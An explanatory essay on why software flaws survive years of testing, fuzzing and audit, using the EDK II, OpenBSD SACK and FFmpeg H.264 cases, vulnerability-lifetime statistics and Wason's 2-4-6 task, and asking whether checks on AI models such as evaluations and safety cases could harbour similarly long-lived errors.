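# Why long-surviving flaws evade review, and what that means for auditing AI models

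## What does it mean for a flaw to survive review?

A long-surviving flaw is an error that stays in a product for years even though people or tools have checked the part that contains it. One example was in EDK II, the open-source code from which most hardware makers build the firmware that starts a computer. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the flaw dated from April 2008 and came to light in 2026. Anthropic is one of the two companies whose AI models found it. Faisal's *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (2026) relays the company's statement that maintainers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had tested it with generated inputs.

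AI developers also check their models, using tests and written arguments that they can reuse from one model to the next. An error in those checks might last for the same reasons that errors last in code, or the similarity might be superficial. Judging which is true requires some background on how people check software.

### A small example

Suppose a bus company sells group tickets. Children ride free and the adults split the price. A programmer writes a function, which is a small named piece of a program, to work out what each adult pays in cents:

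```
fare_per_adult(total, riders, children):
    return total / (riders - children)
```

Here `riders` counts everyone in the group, including children, and the division drops any fraction of a cent. If one of four riders is a child and the price is 1,200 cents, the result is 400 cents per adult, which is correct.

The function mishandles other groups. Three adults who share a price of 1,000 cents pay 333 each, and the company loses a cent. If everybody in the group is a child, the function divides by zero and the program crashes. If somebody enters one rider and two children, the function returns −1,200, and a payment system that accepts the negative amount will credit the customer with twelve dollars.

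All of these are flaws, meaning errors in the program. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to do harm. The lost cent hardly qualifies, but the negative fare does. So does the crash, because anyone who can trigger it at will can stop the company from selling tickets.

To know that −1,200 is wrong, a tester needs something to judge it by. Testers call this the oracle. It can be a written specification, an answer that somebody worked out by hand, an older version of the program, or just the fact that the program crashed. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as a partial function *D* that takes a record of what a tester did and observed, and returns true (acceptable) or false. "Partial" means that for some records *D* gives no verdict at all. They then imagine a ground truth *G* that is always right, and compare the two:

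- *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct: *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*.
- *D* is complete if it accepts everything that is correct: *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*.

An oracle that rejects only crashes is complete for the fare function, since a correct version would never crash. But it is far from sound, because it accepts a fare of −1,200 as well as one of 400.

People also sometimes disagree about the right answer. One person may think a group of children without an adult should ride free, while another may think the company should turn them away. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that every system has one true oracle, or standard for correct behavior, because engineers may expect different things.

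### What each layer of checking can reveal

No single technique is enough, so developers combine several. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists eleven. Some examine the code as text, and others run the program and check its output. The fare function might pass through six layers of checks.

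The programmer tests the fare function on four adults (300 cents each) and then on four riders with one child (400 cents). Both tests pass. They show that the function is right for those two groups, and they would catch a later change that broke the arithmetic, but they don't show whether it is right for groups the programmer never thought of. Some teams use a tool that writes tests by recording the program's current answers. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, point out that such tests catch later changes but miss bugs that are already there. If the tool records the fare for one rider and two children, it will store −1,200 as the expected answer, and a corrected function will fail the test.

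**Code review.** A colleague reads the new function before the team accepts it. This is the first layer at which somebody might object to a negative fare as such, because human readers can compare code with its purpose. The reviewer asks what happens when a group has no adult, and the programmer answers, correctly, that the website's booking form refuses such groups. The reviewer approves the change without opening the form, since the form isn't part of the change.

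A static analyser examines code without running it, so it can cover all inputs at once, whereas a test tries one. It would probably flag that `riders - children` can equal zero. But static analysers produce large numbers of hypothetical bugs that take people a lot of work to sort through, according to the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whose remarks are reported in InfoQ (2026). The programmer reads the warning about zero, remembers the booking form and dismisses the warning. The lost cent and the negative fare are both legal arithmetic, so neither produces a warning, though the tool could flag the negative fare if somebody had specified that a fare may never fall below zero.

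**Fuzzing.** A fuzzer runs a program on very many generated inputs and watches for failures, usually crashes. If a crude fuzzer draws `riders` and `children` at random from 1 to 65,535, the two numbers match about once in 65,535 runs. It therefore needs about 45,000 runs for an even chance of hitting the division by zero, which takes 45 seconds at a thousand runs a second. If the numbers could go up to four billion, the same chance would take about five weeks. The negative fare turns up in half of all runs, but the fuzzer never reports it because nothing crashes. Adding a rule that halts the program whenever a fare is below zero would expose the flaw almost immediately. So the limit is more in the oracle than in fuzzing itself. Google (2017) reported that its fuzzing service for open-source projects had caught logic errors as well as memory errors, including a mistake in how the encryption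 library OpenSSL carried digits in a calculation.

Developers often judge tests and fuzzers by coverage, the share of the code that runs at least once. Black and colleagues ask for at least 80 percent. A single run of the fare function covers all of it, so even full coverage can mean little. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives a similar example from a web server. A fuzzer had run one short function 1,910 times without a failure, yet the function divides by zero when one field has the value 4,312. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a real case in FFmpeg, a program that encodes and decodes video. Automated tools had run one line five million times without catching the 16-year-old vulnerability in it.

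**Outside audit.** An audit is a deliberate search for flaws in an existing system, often by people who did not build it. Auditors can look beyond the function to check whether the booking form refuses groups without an adult, or whether a booking can reach the function by another route. AI models now do some of this work. Ptacek describes them as forming hypotheses across a whole codebase and then taking steps to confirm them. Human auditors are limited mainly by time, so they have to choose where to look, and a clean report covers only those places.

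Customers using the program in the field supply a huge number of real inputs, but those inputs are a lopsided sample. Hardly anyone travels with more children than riders, so a million ticket sales add almost no evidence about that case. Some failures also go unreported. Customers will complain about a crash but won't notice a missing cent, and an attacker who discovers the negative fare has every reason to keep quiet.

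All six layers depend on things that none of them tests. Black and colleagues state that software verification assumes a correct compiler (the tool that turns code into machine instructions) and reliable operating systems and hardware. It also needs a reference to check against, such as a specification or a list of common weaknesses. If the reference is wrong, a check that follows it exactly will pass the wrong program.

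### Three ways to survive

"It survived years of review" can describe quite different histories.

Sometimes a flaw survives because nobody examined the part of the project that contains it, even though the project as a whole had tests, fuzzers and perhaps an audit. GStreamer, the software that opens media files on many Linux desktops, had been continuously fuzzed for seven years when an auditor at GitHub's Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GitHub attributes the missed vulnerabilities to thin coverage. Only two fuzzers were active, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, and they reached around 19 percent of the code. Flaws in the rest of the code had not survived any fuzzing, although the project's seven years of fuzzing would suggest they had. GitHub adds that some projects enrolled in the same fuzzing service fail to build, so they aren't fuzzed at all while their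 developers believe they are protected.

In other cases the check reached the faulty part, but its method could not have revealed the fault. The fuzzer that watched for crashes, for example, could not have detected the negative fare. GitHub describes two other flaws that more of the same fuzzing would not have found, because fuzzers limit the size of each input and the length of each run. A vulnerability in libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, requires an input larger than two gigabytes, while the popular fuzzer AFL caps its inputs at about one megabyte. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, appears only after a counter has increased more than four billion times. That took 12 hours in the demonstration, while fuzzers typically allow each run between one and ten milliseconds.

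Sometimes a competent person misses a fault that is in plain view. The reviewer of the fare function asked about groups without an adult but never considered that the subtraction, visible on the screen, could go below zero. This is the hardest history to establish afterwards. A note that auditors "reviewed the package" doesn't show which lines they read or how carefully, so it is compatible with all three accounts.

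The main reason to distinguish these histories is that they have different remedies. Wider coverage helps if nobody examined the flawed part, but a fault that the method cannot show requires another method or a better oracle. If a reader overlooked a visible flaw, a second reader may catch it, provided they don't overlook the same things. A single flaw can also have more than one history. For example, the reviewer overlooked the negative fare, and the fuzzer could not register it.

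### Evaluations and safety cases

A model evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring method, used to measure what an AI model can do or tends to do. One example is a set of 500 chemistry questions with an answer key. An evaluation has the same parts as a software test: an input (the question), a system under test (the model), an output (the answer), and an oracle (the key, or a person or another model that grades the answers). If the key is wrong on ten questions, a model that answers them correctly loses marks, and no crash reveals the error. Developers commonly run successive models on the same evaluation to compare them. In April 2026, Anthropic used CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, to compare its new Claude Mythos Preview with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

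A safety case is a written argument for why a system is safe enough to use in a particular way, together with the evidence for each step. AI developers adopted the format from older industries such as nuclear power. A simple safety case might claim that a model can't give a novice serious help with making a dangerous chemical, citing the model's low score on the chemistry questions as evidence. The argument from the score to the claim relies on premises, such as that the real task is at least as hard as the questions and that the testers got the best performance out of the model. The score can be accurate while one of these premises is false. The safety case then fails because it depends on a premise that the evaluation didn't test, much as the fare function depended on a booking form that its tests didn't cover.

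### Re-running and re-questioning

Three years after the programmer wrote the fare function, the bus company launches a phone app. The app sends bookings straight to the function, without the form's check that refuses groups without adults. The two original tests still run every night and have now passed about a thousand times, but repeating them has provided no more evidence about how the function handles a group without adults than the first run did.

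Re-running a check means repeating it unchanged on a new version of the system. This takes little effort and is useful. Black and colleagues recommend automating checks partly so that a team can repeat them after every change, and Google reported that its fuzzing service often caught new errors within hours of their introduction. Keeping the test unchanged also makes it possible to compare versions of a program or model, whereas comparing two CyberGym scores is of little use if the tasks differed. But re-running a check detects only differences between versions, and only those of a kind the check could detect from the start.

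Re-questioning means asking again whether the check measures the right thing and whether its assumptions still hold. At the bus company, someone would have asked, when the app came out, where bookings now come from and what used to stop the bad ones. For the chemistry evaluation, it would mean rechecking the answer key and asking whether a low score still supports the conclusion people drew from it for an earlier, weaker model. Re-questioning is easy to put off because it takes the time of someone who knows the system and usually turns up nothing.

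One large difference between the two fields is that a software product persists, with old flaws inside it, while AI models are replaced quickly. By October 2026, half a year after the CyberGym comparison, Anthropic was offering Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The task sets, answer keys, graders and premises of the safety case can persist from one model to the next. If AI has a counterpart to the 18-year-old firmware bug, they are a likely place to find it. It remains an open question whether the explanations for old bugs in code also apply to checks on AI models, and whether developers who re-run those checks also re-examine them.

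## How long do flaws last in heavily reviewed code?

In 2026, AI models found flaws that had lasted 16, 18 and 27 years in three widely used pieces of software. The published accounts are detailed enough to show the assumptions each piece of code relied on. These flaws are extreme cases, though, and only measurements of thousands of ordinary flaws can show how extreme they are.

### The network-boot flaw in EDK II

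A server can load its operating system over a network instead of from its own disk, and other devices on the network may send it error messages while it does. The EDK II firmware copies each message into a 504-byte field, and Faisal describes two mistakes in the copying loop. If a message is too long, the loop should copy the part that fits, but it copies only as many bytes as the message has beyond 504. If a message arrives in several fragments, the loop should advance its writing position by the length of the latest fragment, but it advances by the total received so far. After two fragments of 100 bytes, it is at position 300 instead of 200.

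The code works as long as error messages are short and arrive whole. By Faisal's description, even a message slightly over the 504-byte limit does no damage if it arrives in one piece. If it is 20 bytes too long, the loop copies 20 bytes, which fit easily. A tester who tried this obvious case would have seen a truncated message and no crash. Only a much larger message makes the loop write past the end of the field and corrupt adjacent memory.

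Maintainers, auditors and fuzzing projects had all worked on this code. The Hacker News reports that the faulty length calculation, which dates from 2008, spread in November 2010 to the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. In January 2024, researchers disclosed nine bugs, known together as PixieFail, in the same package's IPv6 code, but missed the copy of the 2008 mistake very near where they were looking. The package has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, so the flaw's survival in its last few years may be due more to neglect than to failures of review.

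Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026, using a system built on its Gemini models. The system cross-checks suspected flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code before an engineer sees the result. Anthropic found the same flaw independently in early September with an unreleased research model, which had the source code but no crash reports. Faisal says the model examined the copying loop and considered the case of an abnormally large error message. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, published the flaw in October and rated its severity 9.5 out of 10. According to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

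### The SACK flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in how OpenBSD handles TCP, the protocol that computers use to send data reliably. The sender numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver reports which ones have arrived. Originally the receiver could report only the bytes before the first gap. An extension called selective acknowledgement (SACK), which OpenBSD added in 1998, lets it report later ranges too.

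OpenBSD uses these reports to keep a list of "holes", ranges of bytes that it has sent but the receiver has not acknowledged. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list contains one hole, 11 to 14. When a new report arrives, the kernel (the core of the operating system) goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any holes that the report fills. If the report shows a gap further on, the kernel adds a new hole to the end of the list.

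The flaw takes four steps to explain:

1. The kernel checks that the *end* of a reported range lies within the data it is currently sending, but it doesn't check the *start*. This is usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.
2. The code can't cope with a range that deletes the only hole in the list and also calls for a new hole at the end. The deletion leaves the list empty, so there is nothing to attach the new hole to. The kernel writes to an invalid address and the machine crashes.
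3. That combination looks impossible. To delete the hole, the range must start at or below the start of the hole. To add a new hole, it must start above the highest byte acknowledged so far, which is further along. No ordinary number can do both.
4. TCP's numbers are not ordinary, because they have 32 bits and wrap round to zero after about 4.3 billion. The kernel compares two of them by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign of the result. This gives the right answer if they are less than 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) apart, as real ones always are. But nothing checks the start of the range, so it can be further away, and then the subtraction overflows. A start at roughly that distance satisfies both conditions.

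A clock face has the same property. Suppose the hole starts at one o'clock and the highest acknowledged byte is at three. Measured the shorter way round, eight o'clock is both five hours after three and five hours before one.

The comparison was therefore correct as long as its inputs were close together, but with the check missing from step 1, nothing guaranteed that they were. A reviewer who read either piece of code alone could reasonably have approved it.

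There is less evidence about who had checked this code than there is for EDK II. Carlini and colleagues cite OpenBSD's reputation and say that people frequently audit critical codebases of this kind. So competent people had probably read the SACK code, but this evidence doesn't show how many or how closely.

Anthropic found the SACK flaw by running Claude Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, essentially asking it each time to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain something interesting, and each run focused on a different file. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the SACK flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

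### The H.264 flaw in FFmpeg

The FFmpeg flaw is in the code that decodes H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into one or more slices, and each slice into small blocks. To smooth the edge between two blocks, the decoder sometimes has to check whether they belong to the same slice, so it keeps a table with the slice number for every position in the frame. Until a position belongs to a slice, its table entry holds a placeholder called a sentinel.

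In 2003 the programmers who added H.264 filled the table with −1 as the sentinel. The table's entries have 16 bits, so −1 is stored as 65,535. The slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit, so in a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice has the number 65,535, the same as the sentinel. The decoder then treats an empty position as a real neighbour and writes outside the memory it should be using. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so the assumption that no slice would reach that number was safe in normal use.

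The mistake also did no harm at first. It became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers refactored the code (reorganised it without intending to change what it did). The 16-year figure is the time since that change, although the mistaken assumption is 23 years old. The flaw is still modest. It lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

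FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz media libraries like it. Automated tests ran the faulty line five million times, a figure that PiunikaWeb (2026) also reports, but they may have covered very few situations. If the slice number was below 100 every time, the tests tried the same hundred cases an average of 50,000 times each. Fuzzers can detect a write outside the proper memory, so the oracle was adequate, but the tests lacked an input that caused the failure. Mythos Preview found the flaw and several other vulnerabilities during several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which cost roughly $10,000.

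All three flaws depend on a quantity that stays small in ordinary use: the length of an error message, the distance between two sequence numbers, or the number of slices in a frame. But people wrote about these flaws because they were old, so we can't infer from them how often flaws last this long.

### Measuring thousands of lifetimes

How long a flaw lasted depends on when it began, which isn't always obvious. The EDK II flaw could be dated to 2008 or 2010, and the FFmpeg flaw to 2003 or 2010. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) counts from the first change that contributed to a vulnerability to the last change that repaired it. The count excludes the time users take to install the fixed version, even if that is months.

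They collected vulnerabilities from a US government database for 11 open-source projects, all written mainly in the programming languages C and C++. For 5,914 of these they could identify the change that fixed the problem. Finding the change that caused it was harder. Researchers and maintainers had already traced the origins of 1,171 vulnerabilities by hand, and Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated the rest from the projects' records, which show when somebody last altered each line. They took the lines that a fix removed, plus some of the lines next to its additions, looked up the earlier change behind each one, and averaged the dates:

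*estimated start* = (*b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*d*ₙ) / (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ)

Here *d*ᵢ is the date of an earlier change and *b*ᵢ is the number of times the search led to it. If three lines lead to a change from 2010 and one leads to a change from 2014, the estimated start is 2011.

This method dates individual flaws poorly. When Alexopoulos and colleagues tried it on the 1,171 vulnerabilities with known origins, the errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days. But they mostly cancelled out, so the average lifetime was only 117 days too long. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore report averages only for groups of at least 20. An older automatic method, which used the most recent candidate date, gave an average 347 days too short.

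Across all the projects, the mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years, with large differences between projects:

| Project | Vulnerabilities with a known fix | Mean lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 1,580 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg | 277 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 1,498 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 1,473 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | 144 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
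| Tcpdump (network monitor) | 115 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All 11 projects | 5,914 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Alexopoulos and colleagues compared vulnerability lifetimes with the general age of the code in four projects and found that the lifetimes closely followed the code's age. A young program can't contain an old flaw, so differences in lifetime between projects shouldn't be read as a ranking of how well each one reviews its code. Vulnerable code was also younger, on average, than the code around it. This suggests that looking for vulnerabilities has some effect, because otherwise they would last as long as the rest of the code.

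In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied the age of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, tracing their origins by hand. Alexopoulos and colleagues think this method is probably the most accurate but too slow for thousands of cases. They cite the study as one of several earlier signs that vulnerabilities stay in code for a long time.

They also looked for an effect of modern fuzzers, which came into wide use around 2016. They expected the average lifetime to rise briefly as fuzzers found old flaws, then fall as fuzzers caught new ones early. They compared memory errors in Linux, which fuzzers are good at finding, with all other Linux vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. The two groups followed similar trends, and neither showed the expected rise and fall.

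One possible reason is that fuzzing is never really finished, so old flaws can keep turning up for years after it begins. A researcher reported a batch of flaws in the kernel's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different team then used a new technique to find more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively. But the comparison is weak evidence against fuzzing. Developers have fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs found by one fuzzer, syzkaller, and most of these never entered the vulnerability database, in some cases because they were fixed before the next release. The study therefore leaves out many of the bugs that fuzzing caught fastest.

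### How many very old flaws should we expect?

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. This is the pattern that results if every flaw has the same chance of discovery each year, however long it has already been there. If the mean lifetime is *m* years, the share of flaws that last longer than *t* years is

*S(t)* = *e*^(−*t*/*m*)

With a mean of four years, about 22 percent of the remaining flaws come to light each year and 78 percent survive. Twenty years of this leaves 0.78 multiplied by itself 20 times, or *e*^(−5), which is 0.7 percent. Applied to the size of the study, the formula gives these numbers:

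| Lifetime longer than | Expected share | Expected number out of 5,914 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.2% | 485 |
| 16 years | 1.8% | 108 |
| 18 years | 1.1% | 66 |
| 20 years | 0.7% | 40 |
| 27 years | 0.1% | 7 |

So we should expect some very old flaws even if there is nothing special about them. Out of thousands of flaws with identical chances of discovery, a few dozen will go unnoticed for 20 years by chance. We could look at each one afterwards and find a plausible reason why everybody missed it, which might even be correct. But the existence of such flaws is not, by itself, evidence that reviewers have a blind spot.

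How surprising an old flaw is also depends on the project. FFmpeg's flaws last three years on average, so about one in 210 should last longer than 16 years. The study includes 277 FFmpeg flaws, so we would expect about one to last as long as the H.264 flaw by chance. At OpenSSL's rate, 6 percent of flaws would last more than 20 years, compared with about one in 15,000 at Chromium's rate.

This baseline is rough. The exponential curve fits the data very well up to about 11 years and reasonably well up to about 14, but beyond 16 years there are fewer flaws than it predicts. Alexopoulos and colleagues attribute this to much of the code being too new to contain flaws that old. The Linux records they used begin in 2005, for example, so no Linux flaw fixed by 2020 could appear to be more than about 15 years old. The figure of 40 is the number expected if all the code were old enough and flaws had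 a constant chance of discovery, not a count of actual 20-year-old flaws.

The curve also fits the combined data better than it fits the separate projects. The median of an exponential distribution is 0.69 times its mean. The ratio is 0.72 for all the vulnerabilities together, but it ranges from 0.77 to 1.02 for the individual projects.

The EDK II flaw raises a different problem for assuming a constant discovery rate. Nobody reported it for 18 years, and then two teams found it independently within about four months. If the chance of discovery had stayed at 22 percent a year, the probability of a second team finding it within four months of the first would have been about 8 percent. If we instead assume an average of one discovery every 18 years, since the long wait suggests this flaw was harder than average to find, the probability falls to about 2 percent. Both teams were using recent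 AI models, so the chance of discovery had probably gone up. A constant rate can describe a period when methods change slowly, but we shouldn't assume it still holds after a much better method arrives.

The baseline explains why a few flaws last five times as long as the average. It doesn't explain why the average is as long as four years in software that many people read and test, because it takes that average as given.

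### The Linux kernel has a heavier tail

Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, measured a much larger set of bugs more directly. When Linux developers fix a bug, they often add a line beginning "Fixes:" that identifies the change that introduced it. Qu collected every such line from April 2005 to January 2026, which gave 125,183 bugs. Their mean lifetime was 2.1 years, with a median of 0.7 years and a maximum of 20.7 years.

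The mean is less than half of what Alexopoulos and colleagues found for Linux, probably because the two studies counted different things. Only 158 of Qu's records have an official vulnerability number. Many of the others are ordinary bugs, which people tend to notice when something stops working, whereas a vulnerability may cause no trouble until an attacker looks for it. Qu's records are also incomplete, since only about 28 percent of the kernel's fixes have the "Fixes:" line.

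The distribution has a different shape too:

| | Qu's records | Exponential with the same mean |
|---|---|---|
| Median lifetime | 0.7 years | 1.5 years |
| Found within 1 year | 57% | 38% |
| Lasted 5 years or more | 13.5% | 9% |
| Lasted 10 years or more | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Compared with the exponential distribution, more of the bugs were found almost immediately, but nearly five times as many lasted a decade. A mixture of discovery rates can produce both results, but no single rate can. If three-quarters of the bugs had a mean lifetime of 0.7 years and the rest had a mean of six years, the overall mean would be 2.0 years, the median would be 0.7 years, and 4.7 percent would last at least ten years. That is close to what Qu found, although other mixtures would fit as well, and we can't tell from these numbers alone whether the slower group is harder to find or gets less attention.

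Part of the difference may come from the way developers kept records. Qu reports that nobody found any of the bugs introduced in 2010 within a year, compared with 69 percent of those introduced in 2022, and treats this as real progress. But zero is hard to believe, and it is more likely that few developers wrote "Fixes:" lines in 2010 and 2011, so the bugs they fixed quickly are missing from this data. In that case, the older bugs in the sample are mostly long-lived ones, and the data overstates the share of bugs that last for years.

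Qu's first, smaller sample avoids most of this problem. It contains 9,876 bugs that developers fixed in 2025, when the "Fixes:" line was an established habit, so a bug from 2010 was about as likely to have one as a bug from 2024. The mean lifetime was 2.8 years and the median was 1.0, whereas an exponential distribution with that mean would have a median of 1.9. Of these bugs, 6.6 percent had lasted at least ten years, compared with 2.8 percent under the exponential. This excess is smaller than in the full data, but luck can probably explain only some of the kernel's oldest bugs.

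One of those old bugs was a slow memory leak that a developer introduced in August 2006 while changing the kernel's network filtering code to stop it from locking up. The leak lasted until August 2025. The developer who fixed it could reproduce it by running one of the kernel's test scripts in a loop for about 20 minutes. A brief test would pass, because a leak like this doesn't crash anything straight away.

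### What about flaws that nobody has found?

Both studies include only flaws that somebody found and fixed, a limitation statisticians call right-censoring. They leave out flaws that are still hidden, which will turn out to have lasted longer.

The effect can be large. If 1,000 flaws enter a program on the same day and have a mean lifetime of four years, people would find 632 of them in the first four years, with an average lifetime of 1.7 years. After ten years, they would have found 918, with an average of 3.1 years. The flaws and the people looking for them are the same in both cases, but measuring earlier makes discovery look faster. This is one reason the bugs from 2010 in Qu's data have an average lifetime of 9.9 years and those from 2022 an average of 0.8, and Qu warns against taking that fall at face value.

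Grouping flaws by the year of the *fix* causes the opposite problem. When a better tool appears, it uncovers a backlog of old flaws, so the average age of the flaws being fixed goes up even though the software is getting safer. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that this average rose by about 43 days per year. They think the more likely explanation is that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them, in code that was getting older. If developers had been introducing fewer flaws and catching up with the old ones, the distribution should have changed shape, but it stayed exponential while the mean increased.

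Qu's data also covers only April 2005 to January 2026, so the longest lifetime Qu found, 20.7 years, is the longest the data could have shown. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports on an older flaw, which Carlini found with Anthropic's coding tool. In Qu's data, a flaw like that would appear to have started in 2005.

If a project gains and loses flaws at a steady rate, we can estimate the number hidden at any moment by multiplying the number introduced each year by their mean lifetime. A project that gains 50 vulnerabilities a year and takes an average of four years to find each one has about 200 undiscovered. A much better method could find many of these in a few weeks, and something like this may have happened in 2026. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, subject to confirmation, and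 that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of its findings. Both lifetime studies predate these discoveries.

Carlini and colleagues say that many of the vulnerabilities the model found were ten or twenty years old, but they don't give a proportion. If flaws had a constant chance of being discovered and lasted four years on average, about 8 percent of the hidden flaws in old code would be more than ten years old. If the model's findings have a similar proportion, they are a typical sample of the hidden flaws. A much higher proportion would suggest that earlier methods had been missing a particular kind of flaw.

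Lifetime data can't rule out that second possibility, because a flaw that no existing method can find never enters the data. If one flaw in ten were invisible to every reader and tool, the lifetimes of the other nine could still fit the exponential curve perfectly, with a mean of four years, and the data would show no sign of the tenth. The EDK II flaw may have been invisible in this way until 2026.

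## Why do tests tend to confirm what their authors believe?

The bus company's programmer tested the fare function on four adults and then on four riders with one child. These are the cases that come to mind when people think about group tickets, and the function handles both correctly. Positive test bias is the tendency to test a belief on cases where one expects it to hold. If most testers share this bias, a flaw could survive a lot of testing because hardly anyone would think to try the inputs that trigger it.

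### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The best-known experiment on this habit is in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it fit. They could propose as many sets as they liked, but he asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

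One 19-year-old student went through these sets:

| Numbers | Fit the rule? | What the student then announced |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | Yes | |
| 16, 18, 20 | Yes | |
| 99, 101, 103 | Yes | Add two each time (wrong) |
| 1, 5, 9 | Yes | The middle number is the average of the other two (wrong) |
| 6, 10, 14 | Yes | |
| 7, 11, 15 | Yes | |
| 2, 25, 48 | Yes | The first difference, added to the second number, gives the third (wrong) |
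| 7, 9, 11 | Yes | |
| 11, 12, 13 | Yes | |
| 12, 9, 8 | No | |
| 77, 75, 71 | No | Gave up after 45 minutes |

The first nine sets went up in equal steps. They fit both the student's idea and the real rule, so nine answers of "yes" could not show which was right. Her second and third announcements were the same rule in different words. In the last two sets she tried unequal steps, but she also made the numbers go down, so her own rule predicted the answer "no". A set that went up in unequal steps, such as 1, 4, 9, would have refuted her rule.

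Another student began in much the same way, with 12, 24, 36 and then 8, 10, 12. But she then tried 6, 4, 2 (no) and 2, 6, 8 (yes), the second of which showed that the steps didn't have to be equal. Later she tried 1, 17, 23 (yes), which showed that the numbers didn't have to be even. She found the rule in nine minutes.

Only six of the 29 students got the rule right on their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. Those who got it right had tried eight sets on average, compared with 3.7 for those who got it wrong. Fifteen of the 22 had not tried any set that broke the pattern they had in mind.

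Some of this may be due to the setting. Wason's instructions asked for as few sets as possible, which discourages extra checks, and the students may have been used to number puzzles with one obvious answer. Once they knew they were wrong, ten of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule got it right on their next attempt. But a programmer whose tests all pass has no experimenter to tell them if the belief behind those tests is wrong.

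### When testing the expected case works

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that Wason's result says less about human irrationality than it seems to. They call a test positive if the tester expects the case to have the property in question, and negative if the tester expects it not to. Choosing positive tests is different from avoiding refutation, because a positive test can come out "no". In Wason's task it never could, because of how the guess and the rule fit together:

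```
[ all sets of three numbers
    [ increasing = the real rule
        [ increasing by 2 = the guess ] ] ]
```

Positive tests all come from the innermost box, and everything in that box also fits the real rule. With other rules, the same guess and the same strategy give different results:

| Real rule | The guess "increasing by 2" is | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
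|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | too narrow | No | Yes (2, 4, 7) |
| Three even numbers | partly right | Yes (1, 3, 5) | Yes (4, 6, 2) |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | Yes (1, 3, 5) | No |

Wason chose a rule that made the obvious guesses too narrow. In ordinary life people don't know which row they are in, so Klayman and Ha ask which kind of test is more likely to expose a mistake. Suppose a share *p* of all cases have the property, and the guess picks out the same share, though not exactly the same cases. Then the guess wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. If *z*₊ is the chance that a positive test refutes the guess and *z*₋ is the chance that a negative test does,

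*p* × *z*₊ = (1 − *p*) × *z*₋, so *z*₊ / *z*₋ = (1 − *p*) / *p*

Positive tests are the better choice when fewer than half of cases have the trait being predicted. Suppose 100 people out of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's theory also picks out 100 people, of whom 50 are ill. Examining someone the theory picks out will expose an error half the time, compared with about once in 200 attempts for the other 9,900 people.

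This is a good defence of positive testing in general, but software is often in the first row of the table. The fare function should return a fare only when there are more riders than children, but it returns one whenever the two numbers differ. Every sensible group meets both conditions, so testers could try sensible groups for years without learning that the function also accepts one rider with two children. They would have to try a group it should refuse. The OpenBSD flaw was similar, because the kernel accepted ranges whose starting point it should have rejected.

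The opposite mistake is much easier to find. If the function refused groups of more than ten, an ordinary test with a large group would reveal it, and so would normal use. Positive tests are therefore good at finding software that does too little, but software can pass them all and still accept too much, which is often what an attacker needs.

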